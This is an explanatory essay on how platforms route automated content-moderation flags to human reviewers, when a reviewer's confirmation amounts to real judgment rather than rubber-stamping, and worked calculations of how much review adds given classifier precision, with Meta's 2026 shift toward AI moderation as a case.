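# Human Review of Automated Content Moderation Flags: Real Judgment and Rubber-Stamping

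## What happens between a machine's flag and a person's decision?

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules, and the law, on what its users post. Large platforms divide this work between software and people. The software examines nearly everything users upload and flags posts or accounts that may break a rule. A human reviewer then decides some of the flagged cases, either before the platform penalises the user or after the user complains. Some reviewers are the platform's own staff. Others work for contractors such as Accenture, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid for this work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

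Software usually screens posts first because there are too many for people to check them all. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for the spring of 2023, which works out to four million posts a month per reviewer (Lykouris and Weng, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, 2024). A few services, including the adult site Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life, have people review everything before it appears, but the British communications regulator Ofcom notes in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that this is uncommon.

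### From the upload to the score

Suppose a shopkeeper finds a racist slur painted on her shutter and posts a photo of it with a caption asking who did it. Her platform forbids racist abuse but lets people quote it to condemn it. Her post breaks no rule, but it contains the kind of word that hate-speech detectors pick up.

Most platforms begin by comparing an upload with databases of known illegal or banned material. The software reduces each image or video to a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and searches the databases for an identical or similar one. If it finds a match, the platform blocks the upload. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, traces the method to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, and to a database of terrorist material that several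 companies began to share in 2016. The shopkeeper's photograph is new, so it passes, and other users can see it within seconds.

A classifier then scores the post, shortly before or shortly after it goes live. A classifier is a model trained on examples that people have already labelled, and it estimates the probability that a post breaks a given rule. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe a recent version from Meta. The model receives the post, the policy text and account details such as stated country, follower count and recent posts. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a label with a probability. Because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, little uncertainty remains when the model produces the probability, and the scores cluster near zero and one. Liu and colleagues correct for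 this by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the scores.

A false flag is a flag on an item that breaks no rule. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier flags a hundred posts and eighty of them break the rule, its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches. The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule, and it is usually tiny. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's review system, cites a figure of 0.10 to 0.11% of content views for hate speech on the platform in the third quarter of 2020. This figure measures views rather than posts, but its order of magnitude is good enough here. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless post in a hundred raises about ten false flags for every real violation on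 the platform. At the same base rate, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Kayyali rightly warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several different measures.

### Thresholds and the queue

Someone has to decide what happens to a post at each score, and platforms commonly use two thresholds. The software automatically removes posts that score above the upper one, sends those between the two to a queue for human review, and does nothing about those below the lower one. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.95 and the shopkeeper's post scores 0.8, a person will look at it. If it scores 0.96, a person will look at it only if she appeals.

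Engineers tune these numbers on a set of labelled posts until precision or recall reaches a target, but choosing the target is a policy decision. Platforms have long removed spam automatically, and some removed much more content that way early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they were short of reviewers. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the other way, announcing that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content".

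One can also derive the threshold from costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that moderates content. A second, smaller model estimates the probability that the first model's verdict is correct, and verdicts below the threshold go to a person. Trusting a wrong verdict incurs *c*<sub>mis</sub>, the cost of an undetected error. Sending a verdict to a person incurs *c*<sub>rev</sub>, the cost of a review, which is wasted if the verdict was correct but avoids *c*<sub>mis</sub> if it was wrong. The best threshold minimises the total cost.

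Bachar and colleagues measure the cost of an error by the business a platform loses when customers leave, so the shopkeeper's silenced complaint counts only to the extent that she, or somebody else, might stop using the service. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices the mistake and so saves the platform *c*<sub>mis</sub>. If reviewers catch only a share *q* of the wrong verdicts that reach them, the saving shrinks to *q* × *c*<sub>mis</sub>, and at *q* = 0 the platform has paid for a review and kept the error. Lykouris and Weng likewise assume that a person who reviews a post always learns whether it is harmful. That simplification is reasonable for a paper about queues, but it may not hold in practice.

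Lykouris and Weng also criticize fixed thresholds for other reasons. Some kinds of post vary so much that even a clear average score hides many exceptions. These may need human review more than a uniform batch of borderline posts, where the machine is least certain and reviewers are usually thought to help most. Fixed thresholds also ignore how many reviewers are working on a given day. Lykouris and Weng would send a post to the queue only when the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the delay it would cause to other posts. Any such rule needs a classifier that is less confident when it is wrong, because confident mistakes never reach the human queue. The benchmark results in *Safety-Flag* (2026) support this. As people take over more of the doubtful items, the error rate on the rest falls faster for models whose confidence scores better separate mistakes from correct answers.

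The shopkeeper's post is now what Facebook calls a job. User reports also create jobs, and two reports of the same post can create two. Makhijani and colleagues describe queues that group jobs by language, region and suspected violation, and a system that ranks the jobs inside each queue. Meta says the ranking depends on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Ranking is more complicated than reviewing jobs in order of arrival, but it keeps a dangerous post with millions of viewers from waiting behind every trivial one that came before it.

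One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested multiplies a post's predicted views by a weight, which rises if a classifier judges that the post concerns civic affairs, health or Covid-19. A post with a small predicted audience therefore moves down the review queue. Waiting times also rise sharply with workload. In one worked example, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of their available time that jobs would fill from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from arrival to decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. While it waits, a flagged post may stay visible, but many platforms show it to fewer people, which is a mild penalty imposed before any person has made a decision.

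### The decision, the penalty and the appeal

When a job reaches the top of the queue, a reviewer opens it and can mark the post as benign, pass it to another reviewer, or take action against it. Reviewers work from internal guidelines that are often longer and more exact than the public rules, and they can send hard cases to senior colleagues. Facebook's jobs take from a few seconds to many minutes, and the conditions behind those times strongly affect what a reviewer can notice. Increasingly, the screen can also show the machine's reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that mark the problematic words in a post, pick out the relevant clause of the policy and write an explanation for the moderator. The outcome for the shopkeeper depends largely on whether the reviewer reads the caption or only the highlighted slur.

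If the reviewer confirms the flag, the platform removes the post and may also suspend the account or temporarily block its owner from posting. A platform that finds an image of child abuse will usually remove it at once, freeze or suspend the account, and pass the image's hash to a clearing house, where other platforms can get it. A mistake at that stage would spread to any platform that used the hash.

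The user can normally appeal, and may be able to choose a reason or add an explanation. A moderator then upholds the removal or restores the post. This moderator may therefore know something the earlier reviewer did not, such as that the shutter belongs to the woman who posted the picture. On some services, a user who reported a post can also appeal a decision to leave it up.

### Before the penalty, on appeal, and over the system

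Human review before the penalty spares people like the shopkeeper a wrongful removal if the reviewer gets it right. But, as Ofcom points out, it also leaves harmful posts online, gathering viewers, until somebody reviews them. Review on appeal lets the software act at once and brings in a person only when a user objects. This takes the platform far less time, but it moves the work of finding errors onto users, and an error that nobody contests stays uncorrected.

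People can also oversee the system by checking a sample of its decisions. Makhijani and colleagues suggest sending some of the posts that classifiers pick out to human labelling queues to check the classifiers' accuracy. They tested this only in a simulation built on Facebook's past data, where the rate of misjudged posts fell as the sample grew. A newer system, described in *Case as Judge* (2026), decides a new post by comparing it with a library of earlier cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds. Moderators now periodically sample the logged decisions and check the recorded labels against their own judgment under the current policy. Such review does little for users whose posts are not sampled, but it can show that a classifier misjudges a whole class of posts, such as photographs of graffiti. A reviewer looking at a single case can't see that pattern.

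### How reviewers' decisions train the next classifier

Meta states, "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology." *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the usual training cycle, in which people label posts according to the guidelines, engineers train a model on the labels, the model flags new posts, and the results go into the next round of training. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so the model keeps learning partly from the old rules. Careful labels are also scarce. According to Liu and colleagues, expert reviewers at Meta need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week, so it is tempting to train on the far more numerous everyday decisions.

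Suppose the reviewer confirms the flag on the shopkeeper's post without reading the caption. Her post enters the training data as hate speech. If enough similar posts follow, the next classifier will score such photographs higher, perhaps above the upper threshold, where no person sees them. Posts that nobody reviews produce no labels, a problem that Lykouris and Weng discuss as selective sampling, so only an appeal or a review of sampled posts could then correct the mistake.

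The sequence is an inference from how its parts connect, but experiments support its crucial step. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some with a language model's suggestions in view. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's own distribution. The model then scored much higher against those labels than against labels made without help. A platform that checks its classifier against confirmed flags can therefore mistake its reviewers' deference for the classifier's accuracy. The effect varies from person to person. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the suggestions for certain types of tweet, but some accepted far more than others. The paper warns that those who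 accept wrong suggestions may reinforce a model's errors.

Facebook has had a partial safeguard, a statistical system called CLARA that combines the decisions of several reviewers and estimates how often each of them errs. Combining decisions helps when reviewers make different mistakes, but it would help much less if they all leaned towards the same machine verdict.

### The division of work at Meta in 2026

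For years Meta said it followed the practice described above. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) wrote that the company's systems might remove a post when they were nearly certain of a violation and would otherwise rank it for people to review. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give AI much more of the work people were doing, wherever the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. People would keep "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems.

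In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review at Meta, and that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to people with knowledge of the plans, says human review of some content could be cut by over 90%, and adds that appeals usually still go to human reviewers. These percentages are shares of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. They don't measure shares of all moderation, most of which was already automatic, or of staff, despite the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

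The Spanish-language technology site RedUSERS reports in *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) that Meta has moved from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators. If so, the quality of those past decisions matters more, because the model now replacing the reviewers learned from them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls the change promising in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, but asks for more data, openness about the results of Meta's assessments, and independent oversight.

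So fewer people at Meta now review flags before a penalty is applied, and those who remain handle appeals, the gravest cases and checks on the machine. In all of these roles, the platform's log will record that a person decided. The entry for the shopkeeper's post would look the same whether the reviewer had weighed her caption against the rule or had glanced at the slur and pressed the button. When is a reviewer's confirmation of a flag a judgment that could have gone the other way, and when does it only put a person's name on the machine's decision?

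## When does confirming a flag count as judgment?

A reviewer's confirmation counts as judgment if it depends on whether the flag is right. One way to test this is to ask whether the reviewer would have decided differently if a correct flag had been wrong, or a wrong one correct. Suppose the shopkeeper had painted the slur herself, on a neighbour's shutter, and boasted about it in her caption. The detector would flag that post as readily as her real complaint, since both contain the word. A reviewer who would remove the boast but keep the complaint is exercising judgment, while one who would remove both is rubber-stamping, even if they only ever see the boast and are right to remove it.

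This counterfactual test keeps the flag the same and changes the post. Keeping the post the same and removing the flag would instead measure how much the machine influenced the reviewer. A reviewer who habitually deletes every post containing a slur would make the same decision without the flag, but would still fail the counterfactual test.

The answer also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer may reject a nudity flag on a photograph of sand dunes but miss that a flagged insult is a line from a song, so the test is most useful for the mistakes a given classifier tends to make. One wrong confirmation doesn't prove that a reviewer failed the test. A reviewer who reads a caption carefully but misunderstands it is still exercising judgment if a plainer caption would have changed her mind.

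### What agreement rates can't tell

Reviewers' records don't settle the matter, because a good reviewer of good flags also agrees nearly always. Let *p* be the precision of the flags, *c* the share of correct flags that a reviewer confirms, and *q*, as before, the share of wrong ones she catches. Then:

agreement rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If 98% of flags are correct, a perfect reviewer agrees with 98% of them, and a reviewer who approves every flag without looking agrees with 100%. A reviewer who rejects one flag in fifty at random has the same agreement rate as the perfect reviewer but catches only 2% of the mistakes.

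A high confirmation rate is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when more of the flags are wrong. If a classifier's scores are accurate as probabilities, about one in five posts that score 0.8 is a false flag. A reviewer who confirms 99 of every 100 such flags can have caught at most one of about twenty mistakes. This reasoning needs a precision figure that doesn't come from the reviewers' own confirmations, because those are what is being tested. Somebody has to find the mistakes another way, for instance by planting known ones in the queue.

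### Wagner's quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for a process that is effectively automated, with people added as a rubber stamp. Because rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part, he worried that a company could escape them by adding someone who has no real influence.

One of Wagner's examples is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for many emergencies. Another is a border police officer who searches passengers picked out by software. In theory the officer may ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because each search also helps to test the software.

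Wagner describes Facebook moderators who had a few seconds for each item, were poorly paid and rarely had any legal training. Some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day. Software chose which complaints reached them, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner concludes that they were labelling a large data set, which is very different from deciding what may appear on Facebook. He suggests that the company kept them partly because machines could not yet do the work and partly to give the impression that people were in control.

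The evidence for that last point is thin. Wagner relied on press reports, earlier research and anecdotes about how complaints reached reviewers, and he gives no figures for how often moderators rejected a flag. Poor conditions make rubber-stamping likely, but they don't reveal how much of it took place or why Facebook organised the work as it did. His seven criteria are more useful, because one can check them against a particular workplace:

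1. Time: the less time the person has for the task, the more likely the process is quasi-automated.
2. Qualification: the less qualified the person is for the task, the more likely it is.
3. Liability: the more legal liability the person bears for failures, the more likely it is that she is there to take the blame.
4. Support: psychological and other help for people doing hard, disturbing work counts against quasi-automation.
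5. Adaptation: the more the person must adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her, the more quasi-automated it is.
6. Information: the person needs access to everything relevant to the decision.
7. Agency: the person needs the authority to change the decision, and should use it regularly.

The second half of the agency criterion is doubtful. Wagner considers a person's agency probably insufficient if she "only very rarely disagrees" with the machine, but a perfect reviewer of flags that are 98% correct would disagree with only 2% of them. Rare disagreement is a good warning sign only where flags are often wrong.

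Users usually cannot tell whether a reviewer judged their case or rubber-stamped the flag. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a person takes part in a decision from whether a person appears to. They say taking part requires some meaningful influence over particular cases. They use "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that looks human but that a machine fully controls, such as a fluent chatbot. A reviewer who rubber-stamps flags also fits this description, although she is a real person. Her presence has the effect the three warn about, because users misunderstand what they are dealing with and lose a meaningful chance to contest it.

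### What a reviewer needs

Wagner built his list from cases, whereas Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions for a person to reduce risk, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't count. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks and what each possible intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can prevent. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk and giving proper weight to the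 interests of the people affected.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not count competence as a separate condition, because it only makes a person more likely to meet the others. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If so, when a platform denies its reviewers any of these, the people named in its log are not responsible for the outcomes.

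In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to express the demand for causal power. They treat the person as an "oracle" that a program consults, and they count a consultation as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. If the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring, though they accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. A reviewer who can only confirm or cancel a removal comes close to this, yet for the shopkeeper the power to cancel is the whole value of the review. Their classification also describes how a system is built, which is not enough for the counterfactual test, because a reviewer who is able to choose either option may always choose the same one.

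For a manager who has to organise the work, both accounts come down to five working conditions.

| Working condition | Related criteria of quasi-automation | Related conditions of effective oversight | What it means for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agency, adaptation | Causal power | The reviewer can reject the flag, and the rejection takes effect |
| Information | Information | Epistemic access | She can see whatever would show that the flag is wrong |
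| Time | Time | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | She can take this in before she has to answer |
| Competence | Qualification | Epistemic access, self-control | She knows the language, the setting and the rule |
| Willingness to disagree | Liability, support | Self-control, fitting intentions | She does not suffer for rejecting a wrong flag |

Formal authority to override a flag means little if using it brings penalties or extra work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats reviewers as having authority only if overriding "carries no career cost under a throughput metric" (a target for the number of items handled). Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let through outputs they would otherwise reject.

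Lack of authority may also affect how people see their own part in a decision. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured what people felt, so it remains a conjecture that moderators in the same position look less carefully. On the related question of willingness, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

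### An exact match to a known illegal image

Suppose an uploaded picture has exactly the same hash as an image of child sexual abuse in a shared database. With a good hash function, two different pictures almost never produce the same hash, so the flag is practically only wrong if somebody added a lawful image to the database by mistake. A reviewer who can see the picture can check this quickly. If the entry is correct, her confirmation adds nothing, but that does little harm because a person already made the judgment when classifying the original.

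If the database entry behind a flag is wrong, the reviewer needs authority to correct the entry as well as to decide on the post. Meta once added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that its software removes automatically, although the cartoon broke no rule. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta restored the other copies only after the Board had taken up one user's case. Nearly all the appeal decisions were correct about the individual posts, but they didn't correct the entry that kept producing the flags. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta says it has begun testing a sweep that uses appeals to find the root causes of such errors.

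Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the system and recalibrate or redesign it. Exact matches mostly need systemic oversight, because checking the matched entry carefully once is better than rechecking each copy.

### A slur quoted in order to condemn it

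In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem calling on readers to protest against the government, spread over eight text images. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women. Meta's software flagged that image and sent it to a reviewer, who confirmed that it broke the rule on hateful conduct. Meta removed the image and put a strike on the account, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. When the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and reversed the decision.

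In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Oversight Board calls it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer who saw only the flagged image, without the rest of the poem, to have recognised the permitted use. If that is right, the reviewer's confirmation could not have depended on whether the flag was correct, however careful the reviewer was or how willing to overturn it. The appeal could not help either, because the second reviewer saw only the same image.

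The reviewers also lacked authority. Meta told the Board that it does not ask its ordinary reviewers to "infer intent", although they may consider intent that is explicit in a post, as in "I denounce the use of" followed by the slur. The Board thought that either problem alone would have led to the wrong decision. The shopkeeper's caption asks who painted the slur. Any neighbour would read that as a complaint, but the caption doesn't say that she denounces the word, so under this rule a reviewer who could see her whole post might still feel bound to remove it.

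In its reply, *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), Meta said that reviewers can judge many images in a series individually, and that showing them more would lengthen reviews and could cause backlogs. It was considering whether to provide the full series only in work known to need context. That could work only if someone can tell beforehand which posts need context.

Seeing the full post is not always enough, either. In an earlier case, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a beaded belt about the deaths of children at a residential school, titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The post included the artist's explanation, and Meta's internal guidance called for moderators to infer intent from content. After an automated system flagged the post, two moderators in turn judged it to be hate speech, and the Oversight Board reports that Meta could give no specific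 reason why the error happened twice. The decisions alone don't show whether the moderators were rushed, didn't know the history, deferred to the flag, or weighed the post and got it wrong.

### An account ban built on many weak signals

Suppose software recommends banning an account as part of a group of fake accounts. No single post breaks a rule, but the account shares a device with four others, posts at similar hours, follows the same pages, joined in the same week and uses similar phrases. The reviewer sees a risk score and perhaps this list.

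A reviewer with full authority, plenty of time and a wish to be fair may still have nothing to check the machine's output against. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observes that algorithms often use hundreds or thousands of data points, which are hard for a person to grasp, and that a risk score of 0.5 means little without context. Gaube and colleagues similarly hold that whether people catch errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are. If the system flags a post that only quotes a slur, the reviewer can see the mistake, but she may not be able to detect a mistaken inference from a thousand data points.

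A reviewer can contribute here if she has the right facts. Suppose one account in a hundred in some group is fake, and each of the five signals is three times as common among fakes as among genuine accounts. If the signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and the probability that the account is fake rises from 1% to about 71%. But a family that shares a tablet might produce all five at once, in which case they amount to roughly one signal and the probability is about 3%. Software that treats the signals as independent will greatly overestimate the probability, and a reviewer who thinks of the family can correct it. To do so, she needs to see the signals themselves and have some understanding of how they combine, and she may need to ask the account's owner. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests using a team when no one person has all the necessary skills.

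Banned users often doubt that anyone used judgment before confirming the flag on their account. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the Board on users who felt that even their appeals were decided automatically. Their impressions can't show whether a person took part. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* reports that the Board upheld the ban it was reviewing at the time. That case was also simpler, because the account had posted severe threats against a journalist that anyone could read.

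### Can a judgment take two seconds?

A reviewer who decides in two seconds can still be exercising judgment, since experts often decide quickly. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they concede that others might call it a mere jolt. It looks like a decision because the overseer hits the button when a worker is in danger and not otherwise. An experienced moderator's quick confirmation can depend on the facts in the same way, and then it passes the counterfactual test.

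Speed is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and Wagner's criterion is rightly stated only in terms of likelihood. Still, a judgment takes at least as long as it takes to perceive whatever could make the flag wrong. Two seconds may be enough for a familiar image. A forty-word caption takes about ten seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a reviewer who confirms a flag on it after two seconds has probably not read it, however experienced she is. Because the minimum time varies by case, an average for the whole queue will hide confirmations that were too quick to be judgments.

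### Judgment under detailed rules

A reviewer bound by detailed rules may seem to exercise little judgment even when no machine is involved. If the manual says to remove every post that contains a listed slur unless the author expressly condemns it, she has little to decide. Meta defends this kind of restriction as fair, and told the Board that "divining intent for hate speech invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". The concern is reasonable, since two reviewers who guess differently about intent will treat the same post differently.

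A reviewer with no discretion over the rule can still find that it doesn't apply. The software may have misread a blurred word, or the listed slur may be somebody's surname. If she would reject those flags, her confirmations count as judgments about facts of that kind, though not about what the rule should be.

The objection succeeds where the manual is wrong. A flag can be correct under the internal guidelines but wrong under the public policy they are supposed to carry out, as may have happened with the Argentine poem. A reviewer who follows the manual will remove such a post every time, whether or not a machine flagged it, and only the people who wrote the manual could have decided otherwise. The Oversight Board wants Meta to rely instead on its reviewers' "agency and capacity for interpretation". That would let reviewers correct more kinds of error but make their decisions somewhat less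 consistent. Until then, a reviewer may understand the shopkeeper's caption perfectly and still have to take the post down.

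## How much can a reviewer add to an automated flag?

Even a reviewer with authority, time and the right information improves on the machine only when a flag is wrong and she notices. The value of her review therefore depends on how often flags are wrong and how often she recognizes the errors.

If a platform has a million new posts and 0.3% of them break a rule, 3,000 posts are violations. A classifier that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts makes 2,400 correct flags and 4,985 false ones. Its precision, the share of its 7,385 flags that are correct, is 32.5%.

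A reviewer who confirms every flag removes all 4,985 flagged lawful posts. A reviewer who confirms 90% of the correct flags and rejects 85% of the false ones removes about 748 of them.

| | Confirming every flag | Reviewing them |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| Violations left up | 600 | 840 |
| Lawful posts removed | 4,985 | 748 |
| Share of removals that are right | 32.5% | 74.3% |
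| Share of flags decided correctly | 32.5% | 86.6% |

The reviewer spares 4,237 people in the shopkeeper's position but also restores 240 violating posts. On these numbers her work is clearly worthwhile, although a quarter of the posts she removes are still lawful.

### When a rubber stamp scores higher

The same reviewer can make things worse on a better queue. As before, let *p* be the precision of the flags, *c* the share of correct flags she confirms and *q* the share of false ones she rejects. She decides *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q* of the flags correctly, while a rubber stamp gets *p* of them right. So review is more accurate only when

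(1 − *p*) × *q* > *p* × (1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of flags on which the reviewer corrects the machine, and the right side is the share on which she wrongly overrules it. When *c* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.85, the two sides are equal at a precision of 89.5%.

Suppose precision is 97%, so that 1,000 flags include 970 correct ones and 30 false ones. The reviewer catches about 25 of the false flags but wrongly rejects 97 of the correct ones, so she is right 89.9% of the time. A colleague who approves every flag without opening the post is right 97% of the time. A platform that grades reviewers on overall accuracy would rank the colleague higher and so teach its staff to stop looking at the posts. Yet the colleague catches none of the false flags, and only the reviewer passes the counterfactual test.

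In a lie-detection experiment described in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the verdicts of a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. They would have scored about 89% if they had simply followed the model. People are known to be poor at detecting deception, and earlier meta-analytic work cited in the paper found that people tend to improve results on tasks where they already outperform the machine.

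Professional moderators can do much better than the reviewer in the example. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, tested reviewers at Zefr, a company that checks whether videos are suitable for advertisers to appear beside. Across 1,500 videos, the reviewers found 97% of the risky ones, and 98% of the videos they marked as risky really were. The best of six language models, all now dated, did noticeably worse. Given the mix of videos, the reviewers' figures put *q* at about 0.98 and the break-even precision at about 97%, so even they would do no better than a rubber stamp on a queue where 97% of flags were right. Their true figures may be lower, because a senior colleague set the standard by checking a sample of their reviews, so any mistake she shared with them would not count. It is also easier to judge whether a video shows alcohol than whether an insult amounts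 to hate speech.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad, which few people believe for every kind of post. Let *k* be the cost of a wrongful removal, measured in missed violations. Review is then better than stamping when

*k* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > *p* × (1 − *c*)

On the queue with 97% precision, this holds when *k* is above 3.8. Anyone who thinks silencing a lawful speaker is four times as bad as leaving a violation up should therefore want the reviewer, even though she scores seven points lower than the rubber stamp.

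The opposite can be true of credible threats. In the first example, the reviewer saves about 18 lawful posts for each violation she lets back up. If one missed threat does more harm than 18 wrongful removals, the platform should act on every flag immediately and correct mistakes on appeal, even though two thirds of the flags are false. Someone has to choose *k* by deciding how the two harms compare, because measuring the classifier or the reviewers cannot determine it. The choice may differ between a deleted comment and a banned account.

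Review also costs money. Bachar and colleagues estimated that one review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. In the first example, the reviewer prevents 4,237 errors and causes 240, a net gain of 0.54 errors per flag. That is less than 0.64, so her work would cost more than it saved. The ratio comes from Zefr, where a review means watching up to a minute of video. It would be lower for short text posts, and lower still if it counted harm to users as well as lost business.

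### How often real flags are right

The precision of 32.5% was an assumption, and the best evidence on real posts points to lower figures, at least for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 540,000 original tweets, drawn from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, which were collected about ten minutes after posting. The sample has 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and 45,000 for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. The study builds on *HateDay* (2024), a set of 240,000 tweets from the same day. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the first author checked every tweet that any of them marked as hateful. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

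The researchers then ran widely used open classifiers and Google's Perspective API on the tweets, without adapting them, and kept the best for each language. They measured average precision, which summarises how precise the flags remain as the threshold falls to catch more of the hate. A random ranking would score about the same as the base rate, here roughly 0.003. The best classifiers scored from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French, with English at 0.11. These scores are far above chance but far too low for automatic removal. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1, a general language model, a definition of hate speech and asked it for a yes or no on each tweet. It found much of the hate, but with very low precision.

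Many of the false flags were on tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. Such tweets made up an average of 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, as in the shopkeeper's case.

The classifiers did better at ranking. Moderators could find about half of all hateful tweets by reading only those with the top 3.2% of scores, but they would have to read about 22 tweets for each hateful one, a precision of about 4.5%. If they approved every flag in that queue, more than 95% of removals would be wrong. The reviewer from the first example would raise the share of rightful removals to about 22%, a large improvement that still leaves nearly four in five wrong. When violations are this rare in the queue, the reviewer's wrongful removals outnumber her rightful ones, just as the classifier's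 did.

People also find hate speech hard to recognise. Tonneau and colleagues examined 423 hateful tweets that three annotators had originally labelled. All three had marked 103 of them as hateful, two had marked 151, and only one had marked 169. A single annotator therefore recognised about 61% on average, compared with the 90% in the example. At that rate, even a reviewer who rejected every false flag would be less accurate than a rubber stamp if precision exceeded 72%. However, the annotators were reading mostly harmless tweets, and a moderator with a queue of suspicious ones might miss fewer hateful tweets.

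Newer models do well on benchmarks. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall above 0.90 on four moderation datasets. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but precision does, so high recall on a benchmark doesn't show what share of the flags in a queue would be correct. *Safety-Flag* reports both error rates for gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5.2. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. About half the items in that test are harmful, so most of the model's flags were correct. At the same error rates, the million posts would produce about 96,700 false flags and 2,400 correct ones, a precision of 2.4%.

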